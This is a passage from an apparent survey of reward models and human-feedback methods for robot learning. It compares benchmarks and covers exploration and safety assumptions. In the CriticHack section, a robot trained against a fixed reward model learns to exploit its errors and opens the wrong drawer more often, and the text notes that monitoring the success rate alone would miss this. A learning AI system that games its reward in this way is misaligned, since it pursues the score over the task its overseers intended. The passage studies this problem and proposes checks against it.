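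A smaller share of the labels comes from people who watched a robot and evaluated it. Many of these come from RoboArena, a project in which evaluators at several sites choose tasks and compare robot policies. They score each run from 0 to 100, state which of two runs they prefer and explain in writing why. These judgements are the closest to approval, although they usually cover a whole run rather than a single action.

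Success and progress describe the scene in relation to an instruction, so they can differ from the owner's approval. A robot can complete a task in a way its owner would reject, such as by knocking over a bowl. An owner may also approve of a step that briefly takes the robot further from the goal, such as backing away to get a better grip. The owner's particular wishes affect the score only if the instruction mentions them. A general reward model therefore provides a common standard for finishing tasks, which is only part of what a record of one household's approvals would contain.

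### RoboReward: turning successes into failures

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) relabelled successful videos to create examples of failure, because a model trained only on successes cannot learn to tell the two apart. The researchers selected demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million from 22 kinds of robot, and gave each the top grade of 5 for its original instruction. A series of language models then wrote other instructions for the same video. If the robot puts a pepper in a pot, the video earns partial credit for an instruction to put the pepper on a shelf, and none for an instruction to clean the pot. The researchers also cut successful videos short, so that the robot stops partway through the task. Natural failures came only from RoboArena, whose human scores were converted to the same scale.

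The model grades each run once, at the end, on a scale from 1 to 5. A 1 means nothing relevant to the goal has changed, a 3 means the robot has made good progress but violated major requirements, and a 5 means it has met every requirement. Lee and colleagues chose this scale after experiments on three simulated tasks, in which robots learned faster from a model that predicted progress than from one that predicted only success or failure. Five grades worked about as well as a continuous scale, and people find them easier to apply consistently.

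The researchers trained two versions, with 4 and 8 billion weights, on 45,072 graded videos. They compared 22 models on 2,831 videos whose grades a person had checked and whose instructions did not occur in the training data. The larger RoboReward model had the lowest average error, 0.67 of a grade, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5 mini, 0.81 for GPT-5, and 0.91 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained specifically for robotics. The highest average error was 1.61 grades.

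A model with an average error of 0.67 could be one grade off in two videos out of three, or it could be exactly right in five videos out of six and give full marks to a complete failure in the sixth. The second pattern would be much more dangerous for a robot that acts on the grades.

Accuracy also varied widely between robots and scenes. GPT-5's error was 0.28 on one set of videos and 1.37 on another, and Gemini 3 Pro's ranged from 0.37 to 1.49. The larger RoboReward model was off by 1.39 grades on videos of one two-armed robot. A model's overall rank is therefore weak evidence of how accurate it will be with a new robot in a new scene.

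Lee and colleagues tested the value of the artificial failures by training the smaller model without them. Its overall error rose from 0.85 to 1.45, which they take as evidence that such examples are necessary for broad generalization. But on the RoboArena videos, which had natural failures scored by people, the error was 0.80 without the artificial failures and 0.81 with them. The benchmark's other failures came from the same relabelling and cutting as the training data. Much of the improvement may therefore come from learning to recognize failures made that way, and the experiment provides no evidence that artificial failures help a model recognize real ones.

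The researchers also examined whether robots learn better from more accurate reward models. In the simulated tasks, a model's accuracy on recorded runs correlated strongly with the success of the policy a robot learned from it (*r* = 0.83). They then had a real robot arm learn two tasks, using three sources of reward.

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
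|---|---|---|
| None (before learning) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion weights | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

Each figure is a success rate over 20 trials. The models rank in the same order as on the benchmark, but two models and two tasks provide only weak confirmation. The simulated correlation mostly compares the same model at different stages of training. It shows that a well-trained model is more useful than a half-trained one, but not what happens when a model with a good average consistently makes one kind of mistake.

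### Robometer: learning from comparisons between runs

In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to use real failures that nobody has scored. (The survey's first author is a different Liang.) Progress labels based on elapsed time make no sense for a failed attempt, because progress may rise, stall and fall again. People can much more easily judge that the attempt was worse than a successful one, so the researchers trained their model on comparisons as well as on progress.

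The researchers built the comparisons automatically, in three ways. First, they paired a demonstration with a failed or less complete run of the same task. Second, they paired runs of two different tasks and gave the model only one of the two instructions, so the run that matched it was the better one. Third, they played part of a demonstration backwards, so that the robot appeared to undo its work. People had usually decided which runs were demonstrations and which were failures, but nobody compared the two runs in a pair.

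Robometer processes both videos together and predicts directly which is better, whereas the Bradley-Terry models described earlier score each clip separately. Separate outputs estimate progress in each frame and whether the task is complete. A learning robot normally uses only these two outputs, so the comparisons help it indirectly, by changing the network that produces the progress scores.

The training data consisted of more than a million runs from 21 kinds of robot. To measure the effect of comparisons, the researchers had models rank failed, partly successful and successful runs in scenes outside the training data. They scored the rankings with Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for one that puts as many pairs in the wrong order as in the right order. A model trained only on progress scored 0.31. Adding comparisons without failed runs raised the score to 0.54,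 and including failed runs raised it to 0.64. The smaller RoboReward model scored 0.50.

Robometer also did better on a real arm, where its scores helped raise the success rate on one task from 20% to 85% in about 45 minutes, compared with 55% for RoboReward. People intervened only to reset the scene. RoboReward often gave full marks when the robot picked up the wrong object, so the robot learned to repeat the mistake. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues acknowledge that they did not train Robometer to predict safety-critical states.

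### Behaviour that people reject

A reward model can rank clear successes above clear failures and still miss what people dislike about a run. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three earlier reward models with RoboArena evaluators. They counted how often each model gave the higher score to the run a person preferred, which guessing would do in 50% of pairs. The models' scores matched people's preferences in 72% to 77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects, but in only 52% to 62% for tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard.

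In one of their own videos, a robot had to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without touching the bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models gave high scores, apparently because the hands reached the lid, lifted it and moved it towards the table. In another, a robot spilled nuts beside the plate while pouring, and two of the models kept raising their scores. These models can miss a collision even when the instruction forbids it, and an owner who takes it for granted that a robot shouldn't knock things over will rarely include that in the instruction.

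Tian and colleagues blame the shortage of bad behaviour in the training data. To support this, they gave GPT-5, one of the three models, examples of failures before it scored new runs. Written descriptions barely helped. Adding videos improved agreement with people by about 8% on the simplest tasks. For the hardest tasks, the model also needed examples with a score for every moment, which raised agreement by about 10%. Nobody had such scores, so the researchers had the model score each pair of runs ten times and kept the scores that ranked the pair the same way a person had.

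They also answer the objection that a model could report its uncertainty instead, arguing that nobody can calibrate its rate of false approvals from successes alone. The linear model of the cup table had the same problem because its approvals came only from inner squares. Another objection is that cameras miss forces, sounds and textures. They do, but the evaluators recognized the bad runs without feeling those forces, so missing senses can't be the whole explanation.

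### Four tests with real failures

For their survey, Liang and colleagues built a benchmark called RRM-Bench-1K, with 1,117 videos of five real robots. The failures in the videos happened naturally while the robots carried out learned policies. Annotators marked when each part of a task was completed or undone, and a program turned their marks into a score for the current state of the task. The score falls if, for example, a robot puts a book on a shelf and then knocks it off.

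The benchmark contains four tests, each of which separates the state of the task from a cue that usually accompanies it:

- **Motion without effect:** A robot makes wiping movements, but the stain remains.
- **A broken constraint:** A robot places an object neatly in the wrong basket.
- **A lost achievement:** A robot completes part of the task and later undoes it.
- **A missing view:** The camera does not show the part of the scene that decides whether the task is complete.

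The researchers evaluated 27 models, some built for robotics and some general. Most measurements concern changes from one second to the next. Only about a tenth of these changes were falls, so a program that always answered "rising" would be right about nine times out of ten. The table therefore gives each model's F1 score for falls, which has a maximum of 1 and is high only if the model detects most falls and raises few false alarms. The general models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, received the whole sequence of images at once.

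| Model | Agreement with elapsed time in successful runs | Ranking of finished runs | Falls: motion without effect | Falls: broken constraint | Falls: lost achievement | Falls: missing view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward (4 billion weights) | 0.807 | 0.314 | 0.107 | 0.038 | 0.082 | 0.052 |
| Robometer | 0.832 | 0.473 | 0.144 | 0.147 | 0.262 | 0.205 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.695 | 0.261 | 0.232 | 0.229 | 0.335 | 0.205 |
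| Flora-Rewarder | 0.915 | 0.572 | 0.274 | 0.185 | 0.317 | 0.208 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.352 | 0.114 | 0.438 | 0.291 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.929 | 0.646 | 0.333 | 0.112 | 0.419 | 0.243 |
| A clock | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first column of numbers gives the correlation between a model's scores and elapsed time in successful runs, a common measure of quality in this field. Scores that simply increased with time, regardless of what the video showed, would get a perfect result, so the measure cannot show that a model recognizes progress. The second column gives Kendall's correlation between each model's final scores and how much of the task the robot completed.

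The models did best on final scores. Of the tenth of runs that Robometer scored highest, all were complete successes, compared with 93% for RoboReward and an expected 47% for a random choice. Final scores could still be badly wrong on the first two tests. Of the 34 failed runs in those tests, Flora-Rewarder gave 3% a final score at least as high as that of a typical success, Robometer 9%, and VLAC-Cut, the robotics model that was best at detecting falls, 50%.

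Moment-by-moment scores were much less reliable. The models detected dropped objects better than wrong placements, since a drop looks like a setback even to someone who doesn't know the instruction. An object placed gently in the wrong basket looks like progress. No model detected more than half of the falls in progress that followed such a placement, and the general models detected at most 6% of them when given the whole sequence.

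Robometer detected 55% of the cases in which a robot lost what it had already achieved, and RoboReward detected none. These percentages are rough because all such losses occurred in just seven runs. In one run, a robot knocked over a shelf on which it had been putting books. Five of nine models cut their scores to nearly zero, while two gave higher scores at the end than before the shelf fell. The whole benchmark contains fewer than 220 separate runs, many of which appear several times, filmed by different cameras or paired with narrower instructions.

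Liang and colleagues conclude that moment-by-moment scores follow elapsed time more closely than the state of the task. In 131 runs, the robot lost progress at some point or never finished, so the state of the task did not simply advance with time. For 17 of the 27 models, the scores correlated more with time than with the state in most of these runs. The difference between the two correlations was typically small, at most 0.05, so the models do respond to the scene. Some bias towards time is expected of models trained on labels that rise steadily from the first frame to the last.

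### When the camera misses the decisive moment

Poor views made nearly every model less accurate, and no model's output indicated that the view was inadequate. In one successful run, a robot put a bottle opener in a drawer and closed the drawer. Claude Opus 5.5 gave a final score of 1.00 from the front camera and 0.04 from the wrist camera, which never showed the opener going in. From the wrist-camera score alone, a robot could not distinguish a poor view from a failed task.

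The experiment partly guaranteed this result, because the instructions to the general models did not offer "I can't tell" as an answer. When these models compared two images, they had to choose between a rise and a fall, and in videos that showed nothing of the task, six of the seven still answered "rise" for 55% to 99% of the changes. When they scored whole sequences, they kept the score almost constant. That is sensible, but a robot making no progress would also get an almost constant score. The experiment did not test whether the models could recognize a missing view if asked.

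More cameras can help. When GPT-6.1 Sol compared pairs of images, using three views instead of one raised its F1 score for falls from 0.35 to 0.51. But some models that accept several views, including Flora-Rewarder, did not improve.

### Training a robot against a fixed model

The benchmark measures how models score runs that already exist. A robot that learns from a model will change its behaviour to get higher scores, which can make a rare error common. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *CriticHack* with a simulated robot that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. They trained the robot on Robometer's scores without updating Robometer, and used the simulator to check which drawer the robot opened.

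Before training, the robot opened the correct drawer in 17.2% of runs and failed by opening the upper drawer in 14.1%. Training with Robometer raised successes by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. The larger RoboReward model also raised both, by 5.9 and 11.6 points. When the researchers instead rewarded actual completion of the task, successes rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6. Because successes rose in every case, monitoring only the success rate would have missed the increase in wrong-drawer failures.

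The researchers then ran the trained policies on a real arm. Wrong-drawer failures made up 8.3% of its trials before training, 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training with the true reward.

Robometer had also passed a standard accuracy check, scoring a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But in most failures the robot achieves very little, which makes them easy to recognize. When the failure is a run with the wrong drawer, the figure drops to 54%, barely above chance.

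Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that rewards high scores but penalizes departures from the original policy. If every run of kind *c* received the same score *r<sub>c</sub>*, its share of all runs would change from *p*<sub>0</sub>(*c*) to

$$p(c) = \frac{p_0(c)\,e^{r_c/\beta}}{\sum_k p_0(k)\,e^{r_k/\beta}}$$

The number β sets the strength of the penalty and works like the temperature in Boltzmann exploration. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and about 0.18 for other failures. With β = 0.5, successes would rise from 17% to 30% of runs and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, while other failures would fall from 69% to 47%. Wrong-drawer failures would increase despite scoring slightly lower than successes, because a kind of failure becomes more common whenever its score exceeds the average of the runs it can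 replace.

The researchers can use this rule to predict the problem before training. They had the untrained robot make between 120 and 512 attempts, labeled each one, and compared the average scores. In a second task, stacking a red cube, they correctly predicted which of three arrangements would lead the robot to stack the wrong cube. In that arrangement, the share of wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69%, and in the other two it fell to zero. The check was correct in all nine of their studies, including seven whose results they predicted in advance. However, somebody has to know which kind of failure to look for, and on a real robot a person has to label the attempts.

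They also found a remedy that works in simulation. After each run, a program returns every object that the instruction does not mention to its original position, renders the images again and has Robometer score the new version. A robot that wrongly opened the upper drawer then appears to have done nothing. With this method, wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9 points, while successes rose by 14.1. Because the method needs a simulator, a robot that learns directly in a real kitchen cannot use it.

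### Ranking finished runs and steering exploration

These results explain why a model can be good enough to rank finished runs and still be unfit to steer exploration. Someone who uses Robometer to pick the best of a hundred recorded attempts needs only the order of their final scores. A mistake may add a poor recording to the collection, but it causes no new accident because the attempts are already over.

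An exploring robot depends on scores for individual moments, where reward models are weakest. If the score keeps rising after an object lands in the wrong basket, the robot learns to put it there again. A scoring error that affects one recorded run in seven hardly changes a ranking, but training can make the wrongly rewarded behavior one of the robot's main habits. Liang and colleagues argue in their survey that a reward model must match the task more closely the more strongly a policy optimizes against it. They recommend testing models on selecting and rejecting runs first and leaving full training until last.

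Another problem is that most of the models tested here score a video of what has already happened, whereas a TAMER model predicts approval for a push before the robot makes it. If the cup is on square (5,2), a model that scores videos could lower its score for a push east only after the cup has begun to fall. The robot could instead generate a video of the likely result of each push and have the model score these videos, an approach that Tian and colleagues describe for choosing between candidate actions. In a state nobody has judged, the choice would then depend on predictions of both where the cup will go and what a person would think of it.

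## Using people's judgements to decide where to explore and what to ask

Training a robot on Robometer's scores made wrong-drawer failures more common because a high score was the robot's goal. A designer can instead use people's judgements only to decide where the robot explores, and define success by something else, such as a picture of the finished task.

If a judgement is mistaken, a robot that uses judgements only to choose where to explore may waste time in the wrong place, but it doesn't learn to treat reaching that place as success. However, it also loses some of the information that approval can convey. For example, a picture of the cup on (5,3) doesn't show that the owner also wants the robot to keep clear of the glasses on the way.

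### Returning to promising states

Torne, Balsells and colleagues built Human Guided Exploration (HuGE) on this separation in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (2023). A person sees the goal and two states that the robot has already visited, and clicks on the state closer to the goal. The person doesn't need to know how to perform the task.

From these answers, a network called the goal selector learns to estimate a distance *d*(*s*,*g*) between a state *s* and the goal *g*. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, with short distances in place of high scores. (The training formula printed in the paper would give the closer state the larger distance, which contradicts the explanation in the text.)

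In each round of exploration, the robot picks a visited state to return to, with probability

$$p(s \mid g) = \frac{e^{-\alpha d(s,g)}}{\sum_{s'} e^{-\alpha d(s',g)}}$$

The number α sets how strongly the goal selector influences which square the robot returns to. Suppose the cup has been on (2,1), (3,1), (4,1) and (4,2), and the selector has correctly learned that these squares are 5, 4, 3 and 2 pushes from the goal. With α = 1, the robot returns to (4,2) 64% of the time and to the start square 3% of the time. With α = 0, it picks each square equally often. After returning to a square, the robot makes some random moves, and any new square it reaches becomes a candidate for the next round.

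The policy learns separately, without human judgements, through hindsight relabelling. If the robot aims for (5,3) but only pushes the cup from (2,1) to (4,2), the failed attempt is still a valid example of how to reach (4,2). The three pushes provide six examples, one for each pair of an earlier and a later square. The policy takes the current state and the desired goal as inputs and learns to imitate these examples.

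Wrong labels need not corrupt the policy. If people's mistakes make the west edge look close to the goal, the robot will spend time there and collect examples of pushing the cup west. These examples are still accurate, because the pushes did move the cup to the recorded positions, but they help little with reaching (5,3). Every visited square keeps some chance of being selected, so the robot will eventually explore from better ones too. However, the policy learns only about places the robot has reached, and with bad labels the robot can run out of time before it finds the goal. A relabelled example may also show a detour.

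On the cup table, even correct labels would be dangerous, because the comparisons contain no information about falls. An accurate selector often sends the robot to square (5,2) because it is one push from the goal, and a random action there drops the cup one time in five.

### What HuGE achieved

Torne and colleagues compared the two uses of human judgement on six simulated tasks, with a program providing the labels. The table shows the distance left to the goal after training, averaged over four runs. Each task has its own scale, and 0 means the agent reached the goal. In the last column, the agent maximized the reward that the program used to produce the labels.

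| Task | HuGE | Maximizing a reward learned from comparisons | Maximizing the program's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing four rooms | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Maze | 0.8 | 18.5 | 0.0 |
| Pushing a puck around walls | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Opening three kitchen doors | 0.67 | 3.43 | 2.84 |
| Stacking three blocks | 0.0 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| Building a castle from four blocks | 0.36 | 12.54 | 12.75 |

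In the four rooms and the maze, the agent did well with the program's reward and badly with the learned one, so errors in the learned reward probably caused the poor results. In the other four tasks, even the program's reward didn't help much, so HuGE's advantage there must come mostly from returning to promising states and learning from relabelled attempts rather than from its tolerance of mistaken labels.

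Torne and colleagues tested that tolerance in the four rooms by adding random errors to the distances behind the program's answers. The agent took longer but still learned to reach the goal. It also succeeded when the goal selector stopped learning as soon as the agent entered the second room, so that the selector had to estimate distances in rooms where nobody had compared any states. Random exploration made up for some of the selector's errors, though the search took longer.

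For the kitchen task, the researchers also collected 2,678 labels from 109 volunteers in 13 countries. They suggested that each person give 30 answers, which took less than two minutes on average. The agent did better with the volunteers' labels than with the program's.

One person gave about 130 labels while a real robot arm learned to pick up and place an object. The training took 20 hours according to the main text and 30 according to the appendix. For drawing the letter U, the person gave 150 labels over six hours. The robot began each task with five demonstrations and improved on both, although the evaluations were small. Errors in the drawing task were mildly irreversible, because a stray line stayed on the board until the end of the attempt. One wrong stroke made the rest of an attempt nearly useless for learning, so the researchers had to limit the robot to a few exploratory moves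 at a time.

### Exploring without resets

HuGE returns the robot to a starting position before each attempt, but a robot alone in a house has nobody to reset it. *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (Balsells, Torne and colleagues, 2023) introduces GEAR, a system that removes most of these resets by alternating between heading for the goal and heading back to the start.

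Without resets, the robot may be unable to get from its current state to the one the goal selector ranks highest. GEAR therefore estimates how often the robot's past experience has led from the current state to each candidate state, and discards candidates below a threshold. It then chooses among the rest by their estimated distance from the goal. In simulation, GEAR reached far more of its chosen states than HuGE did.

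A small wheeled robot in a real living room learned to drive between two corners over eight hours, with 453 labels from 40 online workers. A robot arm learned to push a bowl across a table in one hour, with 200 labels from 22 workers. Both robots started with about ten demonstrations. The workers took around ten seconds per question, so the eight hours of driving required little more than an hour of their time. They judged recorded states, so they could answer at any time, but their answers would have come too late to prevent an accident.

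The experiments included protection that GEAR does not provide. A separate system with an overhead depth camera kept the wheeled robot from hitting furniture, and a person nudged the bowl out of a corner about every half hour. When no candidate seems reachable, GEAR moves at random, which is a poor fallback for an unattended robot in an unfamiliar state. Balsells and colleagues list potentially catastrophic exploration as their first limitation.

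### Exploring where reward models disagree

HuGE directs a robot towards states that people consider progress. It could also be worth visiting states where people's opinion is still unclear, because a judgement there would teach the robot more. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, give an agent extra reward for visiting states where reward models disagree, as Merk and colleagues later did with their drone. The 2022 method, RUNE, trains three models on the same comparisons and calculates the reward as

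$$r_{\text{total}} = \bar{r}(s,a) + \beta_t\,\sigma(s,a), \qquad \beta_t = \beta_0(1-\rho)^t$$

The first term is the models' average score, and σ is the standard deviation of their scores. The weight β starts at 0.05 and shrinks during training, so the agent gradually relies more on the average. The agent's goal is still predicted approval, unlike in HuGE, and the bonus only changes how the agent explores.

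In simulated robot-arm tasks with a program as the teacher, adding RUNE gave equal or higher success rates in every case. For instance, success at closing a door rose from 80% to 100% with 500 comparisons, and success at unlocking one rose from 66% to 80% with 5,000. Each figure is an average of five runs, and the runs often varied widely. The 80% for closing a door has a standard deviation of 40 points, exactly what four perfect runs and one complete failure would produce, so the improvement may be due to a single run.

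On the cup table, the bonus would reward risk. Suppose three models each score a harmless push at 0.2, but score an unjudged push over an edge at 0.8, 0.2 and −0.4. Both pushes average 0.2, but the second has a standard deviation of 0.6, so the bonus adds 0.03 to its score and makes it the better choice.

The bonus is also unsuitable for a robot that gets no answers. Reward models become more certain only when people judge what the robot found, so without answers, their disagreement about the edge is as large after the tenth broken cup as after the first. Only the bonus's shrinking weight would eventually make the robot less drawn to the edge. Subtracting the disagreement would keep the robot away from the edge, but then it would never collect the experience that people need to see to resolve the disagreement.

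### Judging dangerous states before the robot enters them

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, address this conflict by having people judge behaviour that has not happened. Their method, ReQueST, first trains a model of the environment, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. A program then uses the model to construct hypothetical behaviours τ that maximize

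$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

Here *J* measures how useful a judgement would be, *p* is the probability of the behaviour according to the environment model, and λ sets the importance of realism. A person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and an ensemble of reward models learns from the labels. ReQueST constructs four types of query:

- Behaviour on which the reward models disagree most, because a label is likely to change their predictions.
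- Behaviour with the highest predicted reward, which reveals where the models wrongly expect approval.
- Behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, which adds examples of danger that would otherwise be rare in the training data.
- Behaviour unlike anything the person has already labeled, which helps most at the start, when the models' disagreement is not yet a reliable guide.

The person can inspect the second type before the robot acts, and keep labelling until the behaviour the models rate highest really is good.

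Reddy and colleagues tested the method with simulated users. In one task, an agent moved across a square map with a goal region near the lower-left corner and a trap near the upper-right. It started in the lower-left corner during training but in the upper-right during testing, where it had to get around the trap. ReQueST's reward model identified all the unsafe states, and the agent never entered the trap. In two comparison methods, the simulated user judged only states the agent had visited. Those methods identified none of the unsafe states, and their agents ended up in the trap in 75% of tests.

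The success depended on setting λ to zero, which let the program place the agent anywhere on the map, even in places it could not reach. The researchers had designed the task to favour this setting. It works when a state is just two coordinates, since any pair describes a recognizable place. An unrealistic camera image, however, may be impossible for a person to judge. In an image-based car-racing game, ReQueST did best when it showed only behaviour that was possible according to the environment model.

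ReQueST's safety therefore depends on the environment model, which has to be trained on data of its own. Reddy and colleagues collected this data through random exploration and acknowledge that this may mean entering unsafe states. They argue that one model can serve many later tasks, so the data doesn't have to be collected again for each one, and suggest that safe demonstrations or records of past failures could replace random exploration.

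Safe demonstrations may leave out what the model needs to know. If a model of the cup table has learned only from pushes in the middle of the table, it might predict that a push east from (5,2) moves the cup one square further, when the table actually ends there. A person shown this prediction would have no reason to object, so the robot would record approval for a push that would break the cup.

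### Choosing what to ask and how

ReQueST always asks for the same kind of label. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) let the robot choose both the states to ask about and the form of the answer. Their robot already knows how to complete its task but not which actions cause side effects, such as breaking a vase. It can ask a person to approve an action, rank two actions, correct its behaviour or demonstrate a safe action. A program converts the answers into labels of no harm, mild harm or severe harm, and a classifier predicts the labels for unseen states.

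To choose the states, the robot groups similar ones and compares people's latest answers with its earlier predictions. It asks more questions in groups where its predictions were wrong, but still samples at least one state from every group. This is more selective than Active AMPS, which asks for attention in any state without an approved action. The robot chooses the form based on how likely the person is to answer, how much effort the answer takes and what it has learned from earlier answers in that form. It gives a bonus to forms it has rarely used.

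Converting feedback into labels can introduce errors even when the person makes none. If the person demonstrates one safe action and the robot would have taken a different safe action, the robot labels its own action as severely harmful. For example, a push east and a push towards the goal's row are equally good from the cup's start square, but demonstrating one would make the other look dangerous. Ranking has the same problem when both actions are safe, because the robot labels the action the person does not pick as harmful.

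*Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* (2026) extends the method to a real robot arm and changes how the robot measures its errors. The robot now compares its predictions with the person's answers only by counting how many actions in a state have each label. Suppose it predicts that pushing the cup west from (5,2) is severely harmful and everything else is safe, while the person's answers show that only the push east is severely harmful. The predictions and the answers each contain one severe label, so the measured error is zero, and the robot has no reason to ask more about the edge. It can also use this measure to decide when to stop asking, so it may stop too early.

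In the study, 30 people taught a robot arm to carry a soft toy and a rigid box past other objects, some fragile. Each person tried four ways of choosing the questions.

| How the robot chose its questions | Average penalty for collisions | Reported workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen states and chosen forms | 3.83 | 2.34 |
| Random states and chosen forms | 11.55 | 2.26 |
| Chosen states, demonstrations only | 10.50 | 2.56 |
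| An earlier method for choosing the form | 5.00 | 2.64 |

The large differences suggest that both choices matter. The evidence for an advantage over the earlier method is weak, because the gap of 1.17 is smaller than the first figure's standard error of 1.21, and the study reports no significance test for the penalties. People found approvals the least demanding form of feedback, with a workload of 2.11 compared with 2.62 for demonstrations.

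For approvals and rankings, participants watched the proposed actions in an on-screen simulation, so they could reject a collision before the real arm moved. As with ReQueST, this protection depends on how accurate the simulation is. The researchers had also told the robot which squares held obstacles and which obstacles were fragile, which a robot in a new kitchen would have to work out for itself.

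### Learning from people who step in

Much of the recent work with real robots relies on a person who watches the training and takes over when something goes wrong. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, treat each takeover as a comparison. The person's action, *a<sub>p</sub>*, is better than the action that the robot was about to take in the same state, *a<sub>w</sub>*. Besides learning from a reward of 1 for completing the task, the policy reduces the loss

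$$\ell = \beta(s)\,\big(\|a-a_p\| - \|a-a_w\|\big)$$

where *a* is the action it would choose now. This moves the policy towards the person's action and away from the rejected one. The weight β(*s*) comes from a separate network, called a gate. Where people intervened, the gate learns to give a higher weight if the robot's value estimates still favour the person's action over its own. In states from the robot's own unassisted runs, training pushes the weight towards zero.

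The weight only affects how strongly the policy learns from recorded takeovers. When the robot acts, it follows its policy without consulting the gate, so the gate is not a safeguard in unseen states.

Mo and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that had to press a bell from above without tipping it over, push a ball to a target and move a soft bag of sand. The table shows how often the arm succeeded without human help after training. HIL-SERL adds takeovers to the ordinary training data, SiLRI trains a second policy to imitate them, and HACO learns from them without using the task's reward.

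| Task | OHP-RL | HIL-SERL | SiLRI | HACO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing the bell | 100% | 98% | 100% | 0% |
| Pushing the ball | 70% | 36% | 46% | 6% |
| Moving the sandbag | 68% | 16% | 66% | 4% |

OHP-RL needed reinforcement learning as well as people's judgements. When it learned to press the bell from takeovers without the reinforcement-learning part of its policy training, its success rate fell to 34%. OHP-RL coped fairly well with imprecise help. When the operator only moved the arm away from danger instead of towards the goal, its success rate with the sandbag fell from 68% to 52%, while SiLRI's fell from 66% to 30%.

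The operator intervened less often as training went on, and less than with the rival methods on the bell and the ball. But somebody still had to watch throughout.

*A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives people a smaller role. Its model, VLAC, compares two camera images and estimates how much more progress the second shows towards completing a written instruction. The robot uses this estimate as its reward. On four real-world tasks, its success rate rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 attempts.

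The researchers then added three levels of human help, which they call offline demonstration replay, return and explore, and human guided explore. With this help, learning became about 50% more efficient, and the final success rate reached as high as 100%. They describe human intervention as "more of an art than a science", so another operator might not achieve the same gain.

### Taking the person out of the loop

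Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* that constant supervision cannot scale, because people get tired, react inconsistently and are expensive. They analysed the situations in which a supervisor has to step in during HIL-SERL training and wrote rules to handle them automatically.

The AutoSERL system needs one demonstration of the task, on which the researchers mark a safe point to retreat to and a point of stable contact with the object. During training, a program compares the robot's position with a section of the demonstrated path, and moves that section forward over time. If the nearest point in the section lies ahead and is more than 2 centimetres away, the program moves the robot back to the path. If the robot gets stuck near the object for 20 steps, the program returns it to the safe point and replays the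 demonstrated approach. After a successful attempt with fewer than ten corrections, the program turns them off for the rest of training so that the robot can improve on the demonstration.

Liu and colleagues tested AutoSERL on six tasks. The robot learned to insert a plug and a USB connector in eight minutes each, and to hang up a clothes hanger, a correction tape and a spoon in 25 to 35 minutes. It then succeeded in all 50 trials on each of these five tasks. With 20 demonstrations and the same training time, SERL, the method AutoSERL builds on, succeeded in at most 20 of 50 trials. AutoSERL also reached a 100% success rate at least as fast as HIL-SERL on five of the six tasks, without anybody taking over the robot.

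People still had to give the demonstration, choose the two points, and label successes by hand to provide the reward. But a supervisor who only labels results can wait until the attempt is over, instead of having to react during it to prevent accidents.

In these comparisons, the objects always started in the same place, so one path could guide the robot throughout. AutoSERL deals with unfamiliar states mainly by returning the robot to familiar ones. This suits a plug and a fixed socket, but a household robot will sometimes have to act where no demonstrated path is nearby. The path is also safe only because the demonstrator avoided the obstacles present at the time. If somebody later leaves a glass in the way, the corrections could steer the robot towards it.

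## What must be true for an approval to transfer safely

An approval, like a demonstrated path, is safe to reuse only under certain conditions. A robot that uses an approval from one state to choose an action in another relies on at least five assumptions.

### Five assumptions

The teacher's original judgment must have been correct. Policy shaping's accuracy estimate *C* allows for occasional mistakes, but a person can also overlook the same danger every time. Cohen and Hutter (2020) warn in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* that a mentor may not recognize a sequence of actions that leads to a critical failure, even if the mentor would never carry it out. For example, someone who always hangs wet cloths on a rail may see nothing wrong when a robot drapes one over an electric heater. The robot would then apply the mistaken approval to every similar state.

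The state must include whatever matters for safety. Suppose the cup robot's state is only the cup's row and column, and people have approved brisk pushes while the cup was empty. The next day, the cup on (3,2) is full of hot coffee. The robot's table already has many approvals for that state, so a check for unseen states doesn't flag it.

Similar states must carry similar risks. This assumption fails at the edge of the table, where approvals from (4,2) lead the robot to favour the push that drops the cup from (5,2).

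An approval must remain valid as time passes and the robot's skill changes. Cohen and Hutter point out that in a changing environment, an action a mentor once took in some state may no longer be safe there. For example, a shelf that held the plates last month may have a loose bracket today. An early approval may also reflect only the standard for a beginner, and relying on it can become dangerous as the robot improves. A route close to the glasses may be fine for a slow beginner but not for a robot that has learned to move three times as fast.

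Finally, a safe step must not lead into a trap. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of skiers, who avoid going down into a valley with no lift. The descent itself may go well, and someone who judged only the descent would approve of it. In another of their examples, a safe plan and a disastrous one begin with the same action, so that action can't be correctly labeled "good" or "bad" by itself.

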